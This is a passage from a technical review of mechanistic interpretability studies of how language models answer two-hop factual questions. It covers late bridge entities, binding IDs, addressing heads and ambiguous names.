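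Yu and colleagues regard this as partial agreement with Biran and colleagues. The bridge entity arrives late, but some of the second fact is still available, and the model gets the answer wrong because a competing answer gains more than the correct one. The finding also fits the late-selection view, since the correct name is present but underweighted. The finding may apply less to questions in the usual word order.

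### Sending late information back down

If the useful state comes too late, one remedy is to let the lower layers read it. Yu and colleagues added a component called back attention. The model first runs normally. A lower layer then looks over the vectors that the higher layers have produced at every position, adds what it finds to its own input, and the model runs again from there. The formula is that of ordinary attention, except that the queries (Q) come from the lower layer and the keys and values (K and V) from the higher ones:

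back attention = softmax(Q_low K_high^T / √d) V_high W

Here d is the dimension of the query vectors and W is an output matrix. Back-patching requires a researcher to search for the right pair of layers, whereas back attention learns during training which information to carry from higher layers to lower ones.

They first trained very small models on sums of two and three numbers. A one-layer transformer reached 83.8 percent accuracy, and a two-layer one reached 92.5 percent. A one-layer transformer with back attention reached 93.8 percent, with little more than half the parameters of the two-layer model. They then added back attention to layer 6 of four pretrained models and trained it on each of five datasets. Accuracy on Biran and colleagues' two-hop questions rose as follows.

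| Model | Before | With back attention |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 11.5% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.8% | 42.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6.5% | 37.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 8.8% | 40.1% |

These gains are large, but they compare a model with a newly trained component to the original model, which had no training on the task. Some of the improvement could come from learning the format of the questions or the most common answers. A fair control would train a component of the same size that reads only its own layer. The best evidence that the downward connection matters comes from a test on sums with the older Llama-7B. The researchers kept the original parameters fixed and tried the component at each layer in turn. Accuracy rose from 67.1 to 93.2 percent with the component at layer 6, and the gain shrank steadily as they moved it higher. On the Mozart question, the trained component also copied from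 layers 27 to 30 at "mother" into layer 6 at the final word, as the theory requires.

### Upper layers that never learned to read the bridge

Arriving late would do no harm if the upper layers also stored the second fact. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* examines why they often don't, using eight-layer transformers trained from scratch on 40,000 invented facts. Every fact appeared in training on its own, and 95 percent also appeared in two-hop questions. These 95 percent are the practised facts, and the remaining 5 percent are the isolated facts. The paper then tests the models on new two-hop questions with every combination of practised and isolated facts. The last column is for a "looped" version of the model, whose top four layers are the same as its bottom four.

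| First fact | Second fact | Standard model | Looped model |
|---|---|---|---|
| practised | practised | perfect | 100% |
| isolated | practised | improves late in training | 97% |
| practised | isolated | near chance | 97% |
| isolated | isolated | near chance | 84% |

Whether the standard model fails depends only on the second fact. The model represents the bridge entity correctly. The researchers could replace this representation at layer 5 with one taken from a different fact about the same entity without losing the answer. Such replacements succeeded more often as training progressed and accuracy on the new questions rose. Random noise in the same place did destroy the answer, so the model was using the representation.

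The problem lies above layer 5. When the model answers a single-fact question, its lower layers retrieve the answer and its upper layers only convert it into an output word. The researchers checked this by fitting one matrix to predict the final vector from the layer 5 vector. It worked almost perfectly for single facts but much less well for two-hop questions, where the upper layers still have to combine the bridge with a relation. So training on a single fact teaches only the lower layers to retrieve it. The upper layers learn to do so only if the fact also appears in training as a second hop.

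In the most convincing test, the researchers trained only the upper layers on the isolated facts, presenting each as a pair of internal vectors for the entity and the relation instead of as words. Accuracy on the failing combinations rose substantially, even though this training included no two-hop questions. The looped model solves the same problem by running the layers that look up the first fact again for the second. It also did well on natural-language questions built from Wikidata, answering 74 to 79 percent correctly when only the second fact was isolated and 62 to 66 percent when both were.

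These are tiny models with an artificially sharp division between kinds of fact. Shi found a related problem in pretrained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters after fine-tuning them on a changed fact, such as a person's new citizenship of Japan. The models recalled the new fact 97 to 100 percent of the time but answered only about 30 percent of two-hop questions that depended on it. In 25 to 56 percent of their errors, they gave the bridge itself, such as "Japan" when asked for a head of state. Fine-tuning had taught the models to output the new country, but usually had not made them represent the description as that country. Even in a late layer (24 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B), the model's state at the bridge position was closer to the new country than to the old one in only 38 percent of questions, compared with 23 percent before the edit.

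Shi then replaced the state at the bridge position with the original model's representation of the new entity. On fill-in-the-blank versions of the questions, accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B rose from 21–28 percent to 54–55 percent, depending on the fine-tuning method. Inserting a representation of the old entity or an unrelated one at the same position gave at most 20 percent, so disturbing the state doesn't alone explain the gain. Unlike in the tiny models, the second fact was usable here, and the error came from the state at the bridge position.

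With the same replacement, three models without any fine-tuning answered 57 to 68 percent of questions correctly, compared with 43 to 51 percent when they worked out their original bridges unaided. The models knew 86 to 91 percent of the second facts. If these figures are comparable, the models still fail on at least 18 percent of questions even when they have the second fact and a clear bridge in a suitable layer.

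### The cost of storing a fact twice

If a standard transformer can combine two facts only when the second is also stored in its upper layers, it has to store many facts twice. Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* without examining the model's internals. Earlier research had found that a fully trained transformer can memorise about 2 bits of factual information per parameter, so the model size needed to answer a set of questions should indicate how the model stores the answers.

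A set contains N people, each with R relations to others in the set. Naming one person takes log2 N bits. The table lists the storage for three possible methods, with figures for 1,000 people and 17 relations.

| Method | Bits needed | In the example | Parameters at 2 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorise every two-hop answer separately | N × R² × log2 N | 2.9 million | 1.4 million |
| Store each fact twice, once for each hop | 2 × N × R × log2 N | 340,000 | 170,000 |
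| Store each fact once and use it twice | N × R × log2 N | 170,000 | 85,000 |

Johnston and colleagues trained models with 250,000 to 15 million parameters on up to 250,000 invented people. When the models had to answer directly, their capacity best matched the second method. When they wrote out the intermediate person first, they stored more than the second method allows and approached what the third allows. We would expect this if a written name can go back through the same layers.

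Tests on new questions agreed with the capacity result. The models could answer an unseen two-hop question only if its first fact had appeared as a first hop in training and its second fact as a second hop. Having seen a fact as a single question was not enough. The capacity result alone would be weaker evidence, because it assumes that models store 2 bits per parameter, and the researchers measured only about 1.6 for single facts in comparable models. If 1.6 is the real limit, the models stored somewhat less than two full copies of the facts. Trained probes found the bridge no more easily in the models that combined facts than in those that had memorised answers, so what could be decoded again did not match how the models behaved.

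A side experiment shows how a model can get stuck using shortcuts. Small models were trained on data with only four relations per person and ten two-hop questions for every one-hop question. They began by memorising each two-hop answer separately, which used up their capacity. They never learned the more efficient method, because they would first have had to get worse at questions they could already answer.

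Similar failures occur with text closer to ordinary writing. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-2 models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. Some of the people also appeared in training text that combined two facts, in one of several formats. The others appeared only in their own biographies. On two-hop questions about this second group, the models scored 1 to 2 percent whichever format the combined text used, even where they answered up to 97 percent of single-fact questions correctly. Increasing model size didn't help, in tests up to 774 million parameters.

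For people who did appear in combined text, accuracy reached 76 percent, but only when that text left the bridge unnamed, as in a statement of when Zinedine's closest friend was born. When the text always named the friend, accuracy stayed at 2 percent. Karmim and colleagues suggest that the models learned associations for particular people rather than a general way of combining facts. The text without the bridge may have contained the answers to the test questions, in which case the 76 percent would measure memory. The results therefore support the shortcut view at least as well as the idea of a second copy. They also can't show which hop fails, because the people without combined text had friends and enemies only among themselves, so both facts were always unpractised.

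The amount a model has to store may also affect when it identifies the bridge entity. Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Stored Facts Become Available in Looped Transformers?*, trained ordinary transformers on biographies of 20,000, 50,000 or 100,000 people and recorded the depth at which the facts became readable. The models reached half of their final score at 65, 83 and 92 percent of their depth. A model that stores many facts may therefore identify the bridge entity with few layers left. Looped models of matched size that ran their layers four times reached the same point at 25, 40 and 65 percent. Training also affects the delay, since looped models trained to give the answer after every loop could nearly always give it after the first. The study measured single facts, so the link to two-hop failures is still a guess, but it would explain why some models identify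 the bridge entity late and others don't.

### The wrong country in Italian

In all these cases the model has the right bridge entity, or at least the facts to find it. *Bridging the Language Gap* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes failures in which the model uses the wrong bridge entity. Qwen2.5-7B answered Washington when asked in English for the capital of the actress Anna Faris's country of citizenship, but Toronto when asked in Italian.

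The researchers traced both answers back through the neurons and attention heads that contributed most. Many of the important neurons were the same in different languages, including neurons for the United States that respond to its name in English, Chinese and Arabic. Four languages also shared 70 percent of the ten most important heads. But a head that picked up information from the "America" neurons in English picked it up from "Canada" neurons in Italian. When the researchers amplified the "America" neurons during the Italian question, the model answered Washington. They conclude that the model has the knowledge but attention fails to route it correctly.

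This account doesn't fully explain the Italian answer, because Toronto isn't the capital of Canada. The model chose the wrong country and then also got the second hop wrong. The first error may have occurred before the routing. A head can pick up Canada only if earlier layers have already activated it, so the model may have recalled the wrong citizenship in Italian and then routed it correctly. Ruling this out would require asking the model in Italian which country Faris is a citizen of, as the study of bridge routing heads did for its own questions.

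Sun and colleagues also trained only the 40 most important heads on 2,000 Japanese examples. Average accuracy across eight languages rose from 15.34 to 18.64 percent, and Japanese accuracy doubled from 9.99 to 20.28 percent. English accuracy also rose, from 23.02 to 27.41 percent, although English was assumed to have the correct routes. Training the 100 least important heads instead raised the average to 17.58 percent, about two-thirds of the gain, which is hard to explain if the fault lies in a few particular heads. Amplifying bridge routing heads required no training and gives better evidence that the balance between components matters.

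### One failure or several

Lateness and the layer mismatch are compatible explanations. In both cases, a two-hop question fails because no layer above the point where the bridge becomes usable can look up the second fact. This can happen because the bridge becomes usable too high up or because the highest copy of the fact is too low. If only a few layers above that point can look up the fact, we would expect them to raise the correct answer's score only a little, when the model is already moving toward outputting the bridge. The bridge could then outscore the correct answer, which would account for the failures in which Patchscopes could find the correct answer at the end of the prompt.

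With misrouting, however, a model that has selected Canada won't reach Washington even if it has more layers or a second copy of the fact. Both kinds of failure probably occur, and misrouting is probably more common when the model has learned the first fact only weakly, as may happen in a language with less training text.

A missing association between source and answer can't fully explain why models fail. Shi's replacement corrected many failures by changing only the bridge, without creating a link between the source and the answer. But where the combined fact did appear in training, as it may have for some of Karmim and colleagues' invented people, an association could explain why a model succeeds.

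One experiment could distinguish the three explanations. A researcher would take questions that a model gets wrong although it knows both facts, and pair each with a question it gets right about the same bridge entity and second relation. If the model fails on "Superstition" but correctly names Stevie Wonder's mother when asked about another of his songs, some layer must be able to retrieve her name. If the two titles have the same number of tokens, the researcher could then make three separate changes to the failed run.

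| Change to the failed run | If the bridge is late | If the bridge outscores the answer | If attention is misrouted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy in the successful run's state at the end of the title, at an early layer | repaired | probably repaired | not repaired |
| Copy in only the attention weights, so that heads look at the same positions as in the successful run | not repaired | not repaired | repaired |
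| In the top layers, remove what directly raises the score of "Stevie Wonder" | another wrong name | repaired | another wrong name |

The researcher would have to choose the layers on a separate set of questions, to avoid the inflation that affects back-patching, and repeat each change with Michael Jackson's state as a control. The changes should also leave correct answers intact. Massoli and colleagues showed this is possible, at least in a small looped model trained on chains of invented facts. When they replaced the model's representation of a bridge entity with a representation of the same entity reached through different relations, the model kept its original answer in more than 99.5 percent of cases.

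## How a model chooses among entities written in the text

When a model answers from memory, it can fail because the layers above the point where it identifies the bridge entity don't hold the second fact. A prompt that states both facts should remove most of that problem, since attention can bring in a written fact at many layers. But the text may contain a distracting chain, such as one that starts from "Thriller" instead of "Superstition". Early researchers on this problem studied how a model keeps pairs of written items separate.

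### Binding IDs

In *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) told LLaMA 30B that Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob in the capital city of Thailand, then asked which city Bob lives in. Thailand is the bridge entity, which the model takes from the text before recalling Bangkok from memory. If it picks France instead, it gets the answer wrong.

They proposed that the model attaches an abstract mark, a binding ID, to everything in the same pair. Alice and France get one mark, and Bob and Thailand get another. When the question mentions Bob, the model retrieves the country that carries Bob's mark. In its simplest form, the mark is a vector that the model adds to whatever it already represents at that position:

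state at a country = vector for the country + mark for its pair

The same holds for names, which have their own vectors and marks. If this is right, swapping the marks without changing the names or countries should reverse the answers. To isolate the marks, Feng and Steinhardt averaged the model's states at the second country over many prompts and subtracted the average for the first country. The particular countries average out, leaving the difference between the two marks. They added this difference to the state at France and subtracted it from the state at Thailand, so France now carried Bob's mark. They did the same for the names. The table gives the model's accuracy.

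| Marks exchanged on | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 99% | 100% |
| the countries | 0% | 3% |
| the names | 0% | 1% |
| both | 97% | 99% |

The last row is the most convincing because exchanging both sets of marks restored the original pairs and the original answers. If the intervention had simply damaged the model's states, doing it twice should have made the results worse. Using random vectors in place of the marks changed almost nothing.

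Feng and Steinhardt also altered the position encodings, which give attention each word's position, so that the two names gradually swapped positions. The answers barely changed, so the binding ID must belong to the state itself and not to its location in the text. Every sufficiently large LLaMA and Pythia model they tested used binding IDs, and IDs taken from one task worked in others. In one question-answering task, however, a model bound the two items directly instead.

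### Three ways to find the right pair

Feng and Steinhardt's main experiments used only two pairs, for which a mark meaning "first" or "second" is enough. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested longer lists on nine models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

In a short version of their test, the model reads that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and must say what Tim loves. In another prompt, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the model must say what Ann loves. At a layer just before the model retrieves its answer, the researchers copied its state at the last position of the Ann prompt into the same position of the Tim prompt. The model's new answer shows what the copied state specified.

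| Answer after copying | What the state specified | Name of the mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| jam | the second pair in the list | positional |
| ale | the pair that contains Ann | lexical |
| pie | the word "pie" itself | reflexive |
| tea | nothing that affected the answer | none |

The positional mechanism is close to a binding ID. "Position" here means a pair's place in the order of pairs, which the model has already encoded in its states before a researcher moves them. The mechanism is therefore consistent with the finding that moving the names had little effect.

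A transformer needs something like the reflexive mechanism, even though it looks circular, because attention only reaches backwards. If the question is who loves tea, the answer, Tim, comes before "tea" in the text, so the state at "Tim" can't contain anything about tea. The model therefore has to locate Tim in an earlier step and pass on a pointer to him. The answer "pie" could also mean that the copied state already contained the answer itself. To rule this out, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the Ann prompt so that its answer was "cod", a word missing from the Tim prompt. Copying the state no longer made the model give the Ann prompt's answer, as we would expect if the state held a pointer, because the Tim prompt had no "cod" to point to. When they copied the state from one layer later, the model did answer "cod".

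With 20 groups of entities, the positional mechanism controlled the answers of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 almost alone when it pointed to the first or last group. In the middle of the list, it explained only about 20 percent of the answers. Many of the unexplained answers came from neighbouring groups, so the mechanism indicated the position only approximately. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms supply the missing precision. The lexical mechanism dominates when the answer comes last in its group, and the reflexive mechanism dominates when it comes first. The model uses both when the answer is in between.

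Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three in a formula for the score of group i:

score(i) = w_pos · N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex · [i = i_L] + w_ref · [i = i_R]

i_P, i_L and i_R are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms pick. N is a bell curve centred on i_P, and its width σ depends on how far down the list i_P is. Each square bracket equals 1 if its statement is true and 0 otherwise, so the lexical and reflexive terms each raise the score of only one group. The weights w are fitted to the model's behaviour.

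The sharp terms matter in the middle of a list. For example, if the bell curve gives 3 points to group 10 and 2 points each to groups 9 and 11, group 10 has a probability of only 58 percent among the three. If the lexical mechanism adds 3 points to group 10, its probability rises to 96 percent.

On a scale from 0 to 1, the formula's agreement with the model's own probabilities averaged 0.95. A version with only the positional mechanism, pointing to exactly one group, scored 0.44, worse than spreading the probability evenly over all groups (0.50). As the theory predicts, the importance of the other terms depends on where the answer comes in its group. When the answer comes first, agreement falls to 0.69 without the reflexive term but only to 0.94 without the lexical term. When it comes last, agreement falls to 0.75 without the lexical term and 0.92 without the reflexive term.

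The 95 percent figure measures the similarity of two probability distributions, not the share of answers predicted correctly, and it comes from one small model on one task. Each of the model's distributions is an average over 150 interventions, so the formula describes the model's average behavior and may be less accurate on a single prompt.

When the researchers added filler sentences between the groups, up to 10,000 tokens in total, the lexical mechanism weakened and the positional one became even less precise, especially in the first half of the text. They suggest this could explain why models often overlook information in the middle of long documents.

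### A second chain of the same form

All of these tasks require the model to follow one written link, but a two-hop question about a text requires two. In *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave the base Llama 2 7B model six kinds of short two-hop text. In one kind, the text states that Ben is the father of Jack and Jack is the father of Luke, and the model has to complete it with the name of Ben's grandson. The model can do this when the text contains nothing else. When the researchers added a second chain, such as another grandfather, father and son, the probability of the right answer fell by about half on every topic they tried.

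We would expect a fall by half if the model chose between the two grandsons at random. With more chains, the right name was also about as probable as any single wrong one. The figures are averages over 1,000 prompts, though, so they don't show whether the model splits its probability among the names on every prompt or puts most of it on the name from a wrong chain on many of them.

To find out how such guessing might work, Guo and colleagues trained a transformer with three layers and one attention head per layer. Each training text mixed together five chains of arbitrary symbols, with each chain's first link always appearing before its second. Over about the first 400 training steps, the model learned to name the end of one of the chains, but not necessarily the right one. Its accuracy rose abruptly after about 800 steps and eventually became almost perfect. Skipping the MLP layers made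 almost no difference, so the model relies almost entirely on attention.

The mechanism is easier to follow with songs. Suppose the text gives four pairs in this order: "Superstition" and Stevie Wonder, "Thriller" and Michael Jackson, Wonder and Lula, Jackson and Katherine. The question then ends with "Superstition". During the guessing stage, the layers work as follows:

- Layer 1: the second item of each pair copies the first. The position of "Wonder" now also records "Superstition".
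- Layer 2: the second item of each pair attends equally to the first items of all pairs so far and stores a mixture of them.
- Layer 3: the last position attends equally to the second items of all pairs. Each of them raises its own score and lowers the scores of the first items it has stored.

If every contribution counts for one point, the scores are these.

| Candidate | Raised by | Lowered by | Total |
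|---|---|---|---|
| Wonder | itself | Lula, Katherine | −1 |
| Jackson | itself | Katherine | 0 |
| Lula | itself | nothing | 1 |
| Katherine | itself | nothing | 1 |

The singers lose their points because each is also the first item of a later pair. The two mothers tie, and the model guesses between them. The method doesn't use the song in the question, so it is a shortcut that finds the kind of thing that can be an answer without identifying the singer. In the real network's attention maps from step 400, however, positions in the first layer attend evenly to everything before them, not only to the other item in their pair.

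After the abrupt improvement, the model uses what Guo and colleagues call a sequential query. Layer 1 copies as before. In layer 2, the last position attends to and copies "Wonder", the item that has "Superstition" stored with it. In layer 3, the last position attends to "Lula", the item that has "Wonder" stored with it. Each further hop would take one more layer.

Earlier theoretical work had proposed a different solution. In layer 2, Lula's position would find the earlier mention of Wonder and copy "Superstition" from it, and Katherine's position would copy "Thriller" in the same way. The last position would then only have to pick the mother tagged with the right song. This model would resolve both chains before selecting one, as in the late-selection view, and would need far fewer layers for long chains. The trained model instead learned the sequential query, in which it selects one singer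 and then looks for that singer's mother, and this fits the identify-then-use view.

Guo and colleagues also simulated the sequential query alone, using one number for the strength of each of its three steps. The simulation learned just as abruptly but had no slow early phase, which supports their claim that the guessing mechanism produces that phase.

Guo and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 1,000 prompts that each contained one distracting chain. Afterwards the model gave the right answer a high probability even with five chains in the text. They had predicted this, because a sequential query works for any number of chains. But tagging each mother with her song would also work for any number, and they measured only the output probabilities of the large models. The experiment therefore shows that Llama 2 can quickly learn to ignore distractors on prompts like these, but not that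 it learned to do so by a sequential query.

Three other untuned models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and OLMo 7B, responded much like Llama 2 to a single distracting chain. With more distracting chains, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 did better than Llama 2, and OLMo did worse.

### Addressing heads

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Read the Route*, looked inside a larger model, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B, as it read ordinary documents. They were addressing a practical problem in search. A system that receives the question "Where did the author of *Princeps Pastorum* die?" easily finds a passage about that text, but it often misses the biography of its author, Pope John XXIII, whom the question never names. They wanted to know whether the model identifies him while it reads the retrieved passages and the question, before it writes anything.

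For this they measured how much of an attention head's output comes from the mentions of a particular entity. For head h, a word t in the question and a candidate entity e, the share is

s_h(t, e) = ‖ sum of α_h(t, j) · W v(j) over the mentions of e ‖ / ‖ the same sum over all positions ‖

α_h(t, j) is the attention weight from word t to position j, and W v(j) is the vector the head would write if it attended only to position j. The double bars denote a vector's length.

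Suppose a head at the word "author" gives 20 percent of its attention to "John XXIII", where W v is (15, 0), and 80 percent to another word, where W v is (0, 5). John XXIII contributes 0.2 × (15, 0) = (3, 0), and the other word contributes 0.8 × (0, 5) = (0, 4). The head's output is their sum, (3, 4), with length 5, so the share for John XXIII is 3/5, or 0.6, compared with an attention weight of 0.2. The other word's share is 4/5, or 0.8. Since shares need not add up to 1, they are better for ranking candidates than for dividing the output among them.

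An entity's pointer score for a head is its highest share at any word of the question, rescaled so that the candidates are comparable. To find the relevant heads, the researchers generated 600 probes, each containing a passage, the nine passages most similar to it, and a question built around a description of one entity. They ranked all 1,152 heads by how highly each one placed the described entity and kept the best eight, which they call addressing heads. All eight are in layers 18 to 22 of the model's 36 layers.

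On 400 new probes, the eight heads together ranked the right entity first 59.0 percent of the time. On bridge entities from MuSiQue, a set of two- to four-hop questions about documents, they did so 55.3 percent of the time. The best alternative, which compared numerical summaries of the question and of each candidate, was right 37.0 percent of the time on the probes and 34.2 percent on MuSiQue.

### Where in the question the model finds each bridge

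Some MuSiQue questions describe one bridge through another, as in a question about the birthplace of the director of a film based on someone's novel. Liu, Tang and colleagues found that each bridge scored highest at a word in its own description 2.2 to 2.7 times as often as the length of that description would predict. For the second bridge of three-hop questions, the top-scoring entity at those words was correct 64.0 percent of the time, compared with 34.0 percent by chance. For the third bridge of four-hop questions, it was correct 53.5 percent of the time, compared with 23.0 percent by chance.

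The later bridges rank much lower at the last word of the question, where the model would begin its answer. The third bridge of a four-hop question was among the five best candidates 85.0 percent of the time when the researchers used the scores from every word, but only 36.2 percent of the time when they used the last word alone. The model therefore seems to work out each entity where the question describes it, rather than carrying all its candidates to the end and choosing there.

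The order of the steps is less clear because the study does not break the scores down by layer. If the model needs one bridge to find the next, heads in higher layers should resolve the later bridges. But the heads could also find some later bridges directly, for example if only one passage is about a director.

### Removing the heads

To test whether Qwen3-4B's answers depend on the eight heads, the researchers replaced the heads' output with its average while the model answered 304 two-hop MuSiQue questions. Each prompt contained the two relevant passages and four distracting ones. The questions came in two versions, one describing the bridge entity and the other naming it.

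| What the researchers removed | Accuracy, bridge described | Accuracy, bridge named |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 40.1% | 62.5% |
| the eight addressing heads | 19.7% | 53.6% |
| the same heads, only at the words of the description | 27.0% | |
| the same heads, at as many other words | 37.2% | |
| eight random heads from layers 18 to 22 | 36.1–38.1% | 59.5–61.2% |

Without the heads, the model loses half of its correct answers when it has to work out the bridge entity from a description, and about a seventh when the question names it. The drop is 11.5 points larger with a description than with a name (95 percent confidence interval 3.9 to 19.1), so the difference is real but its size is uncertain. Most of the drop comes from the words of the description, which agrees with the pointer scores. The study of bridge routing heads did not compare described and named entities in this way.

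When a question names the bridge entity, removing these heads still hurts performance more than removing random heads, so they aren't used only for descriptions. Without them, the model still answers about one in five questions that describe the bridge entity, perhaps through other heads, from memory, or because the passages contain only one plausible answer.

Another experiment tested whether the heads follow the text or rely on familiar names. When the researchers edited passages so that the description applied to a made-up name, that name became the top candidate in 25 percent of cases. When they gave the made-up name to another entity of the same type in the passage, it came top in 3 percent, so the heads do respond to what the text says about a name. The original names came top in 59.0 percent of cases, which suggests that the model's knowledge of real entities may also help, although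 the two sets of probes differ.

The heads' ranking hardly changed when the researchers removed the position encodings from their attention, but it became much worse when the model processed the passages separately from the question. The match therefore depends on content, and the model makes it as it processes the passages and question together. These heads could still be using an ordering mark like the one Feng and Steinhardt found, because such a mark would survive the removal of position encodings.

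The same selection procedure found eight useful heads in Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, always in the middle layers. In each case they helped a search system retrieve the passages a question needs. With Qwen3-4B, the share of needed passages among the top five results rose from 74.7 to 83.1 percent. Only the experiments on Qwen3-4B show that a model's own answers depend on the heads.

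### Seven sentences that defeat most models

However, Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that most of the models of similar size he trained could not answer a two-hop question even in a very short text. He trained transformers and "linear" models, which compress earlier text into a memory of fixed size, from scratch on web text. The models had 1.3, 3 or 8 billion parameters, and the main comparison covers 24 combinations of size and design, each trained on a trillion tokens.

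The prompt gives the birth years of three people, then introduces three new people, each born in the same year as one of the first three. It ends with a question about the birth year of one of the new people. If Anna was born in 1987 and Tom was born in the same year as Anna, the answer for Tom is 1987. All names and years are random, and the prompt is about 100 tokens long. A model that picks one of the three years at random will be right 33.3 percent of the time.

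Of the 24 combinations, 22 scored within 5 points of that rate, including all four transformers with 1.3 or 3 billion parameters. The exceptions were the two 8-billion-parameter transformers, which scored about 50 percent but lost most of their advantage when Allen-Zhu mixed 500 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text into the prompt. If these two models guess whenever they don't solve a question, a score of 50 percent means they solve only a quarter of the questions (0.25 + 0.75 × 1/3 = 0.5).

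Every model could handle the format, scoring at least 99.1 percent when the text stated five people's birth years directly and the model was asked for one of them. Replacing years with cities or colleges, changing the wording of the question, and combining attention with linear layers did not make two-hop answers reliable. The guessing mechanism of Guo and colleagues would produce a score near 33.3 percent, since it finds the possible answers regardless of whom the question is about. Such a score doesn't prove that the models used this mechanism, because Allen-Zhu did not examine their internal states.

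### Why Qwen3-4B does better

The performance gap between the two studies is larger than their accuracies suggest. Qwen3-4B scored 40.1 percent on MuSiQue, where answers are open-ended and random guessing would rarely succeed, while a model can score 33.3 percent on the birth-year test without understanding the links at all. So there is a real difference to explain, at least between Qwen3-4B and Allen-Zhu's smaller transformers.

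Size can't be the whole explanation. It did matter in Allen-Zhu's experiment, where only the largest transformers did better than guessing. But Qwen3-1.7B, which is smaller than his 3-billion-parameter models, has useful addressing heads, and a network with three attention heads can follow two links perfectly once its training requires it. So the architecture can do the task at a very small scale, but not every model learns to.

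Training data is therefore a better candidate, and Allen-Zhu favours it. Ordinary web text may seldom require a model to follow two links through unfamiliar names. In his earlier experiments with synthetic text, transformers with fewer than 100 million parameters learned to follow several links when their training included examples of this. He recommends adding such examples early in training. The amount of text may matter too. Llama 3.1 8B trained on about 15 times as many tokens as his 8-billion-parameter models. In Guo and colleagues' tests, it also did better than Llama 2 when the text contained several distracting chains. This evidence is only suggestive, because the content of the models' training text also differs.

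The studies also differ in whether their models had been through post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and reason. Neither Allen-Zhu nor Guo and colleagues tested models that had, but the Qwen3-4B in the study of addressing heads had been through it. Allen-Zhu doubts that post-training can easily add a basic skill that is missing. In his earlier work, models that had never seen errors corrected did not learn to correct them from a short period of fine-tuning. The Llama 2 7B result is evidence against this view, since 1,000 prompts were enough to make the model ignore distracting chains. Allen-Zhu could still be right if Llama 2 already had part of the skill, as his largest transformers seem to, or if it learned something that works only for prompts of the same kind.

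The form of the task probably also explains much of the difference. In the birth-year test, every name is random and every statement of a kind has the same wording, so the model can find the right year only by following the link. In a MuSiQue question, it has more clues, because the passages are about different subjects, words such as "author" and "died" narrow the choice, and the model may know the people involved. The weaker result for made-up names suggests that Qwen3-4B uses some of these clues. It also doesn't need to be able to name the bridge on request to answer correctly, as separate bridge questions about Shirley Temple showed for Gemma.

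These explanations could all be partly right, because the studies differ in all of these respects. Giving Qwen3-4B the birth-year test before and after post-training would distinguish between two of them. If both versions passed, the cause would lie in the original training. If both failed, the addressing heads would depend on cues that are present in natural documents but not in random names.

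## How a model handles one name shared by several entities

In the tests so far, nearly every candidate had its own name. *DEEPAMBIGQA* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2025) is a set of multi-hop questions, half of which contain a name that several entities share. Its opening example is "Which actor from the film Heat won at least one Academy Award?" This question is harder because several films are titled *Heat*, each with its own cast. Someone asking about the 1995 crime film expects the answer to include Al Pacino and Robert De Niro, but the answer for another *Heat* would be other actors, or perhaps none.

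When a title could refer to two different source entities, the question has two sets of answers. Another question in the set asks for films directed by cast members of *City of God*. The answers include *The Dead Girl's Feast* if the title refers to the 2002 film, and *Lucifer* and *Bro Daddy* if it refers to a 2011 film of the same name.

Resolving one ambiguous word can also hide the ambiguity of another. Park, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *MARCH*, give the example of a question about the best-selling pickup from the company that makes the Mustang. "Mustang" can mean a Ford car or a Fender guitar, and "pickup" can mean a truck or a part of an electric guitar. If a model interprets "Mustang" as the car, nothing else in the question points to the guitar part. Park and colleagues classified 2,085 questions that people had put to chatbots and found that 13 percent were both ambiguous and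 multi-hop.

A model can fail on these questions in two ways. If the wording makes clear which *Heat* the user means, the model can still answer about a different one. If the wording leaves this open, an answer about the most famous *Heat* isn't wrong, but it leaves out other valid answers. Most published scores measure missing answers and give little evidence of how often a model picks the wrong entity.

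### From the pieces of a name to a person

A name usually takes several tokens, and each token may belong to the names of many people. Google DeepMind's interpretability team studied how Pythia 2.8B gets from an athlete's name to the athlete's sport. They used 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50 percent. They describe three stages:

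- In layers 0 and 1, attention heads bring the earlier tokens of the name to its last token. The combined vector contains the pieces of the name but doesn't yet reveal the sport.
- In layers 2 to 6, MLP layers turn this combination into a representation of the athlete, from which a linear classifier can read the sport.
- From about layer 16, attention heads carry the sport to the end of the prompt.

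For two-token names, the first stage mostly just adds a vector for the first name to a vector for the surname. The model encodes a token differently in each role, so it can distinguish "Duncan" as a first name from "Duncan" as a surname.

The researchers tested this account by simplifying the model. When they replaced everything from layer 16 upwards with a classifier built from the weights of one attention head, accuracy fell only from 100 to 98 percent. They also replaced the output of every attention head from layer 2 onwards with its average and removed the text before the name. They could still read the sport with 85 percent accuracy at layer 6, and with up to 94 percent when they included more MLP layers. Guessing among three sports would give about 33 percent.

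The model therefore looks up these athletes mostly from their names. But the basketball player Michael Jordan and the machine learning researcher Michael Jordan have the same tokens, so a lookup that used only the name would produce the same representation for both, probably dominated by the man who appears more often in the training text. To tell them apart, the model has to use the surrounding words, either during the lookup or at a later position.

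The study doesn't show how a model handles a shared name. The text the researchers removed was an example about golf, which contained no clue to anyone's identity. Their selection of athletes would also tend to exclude a minor player with a famous namesake, because the model would be unlikely to give that player's sport a probability above 50 percent.

### Two places called Georgia

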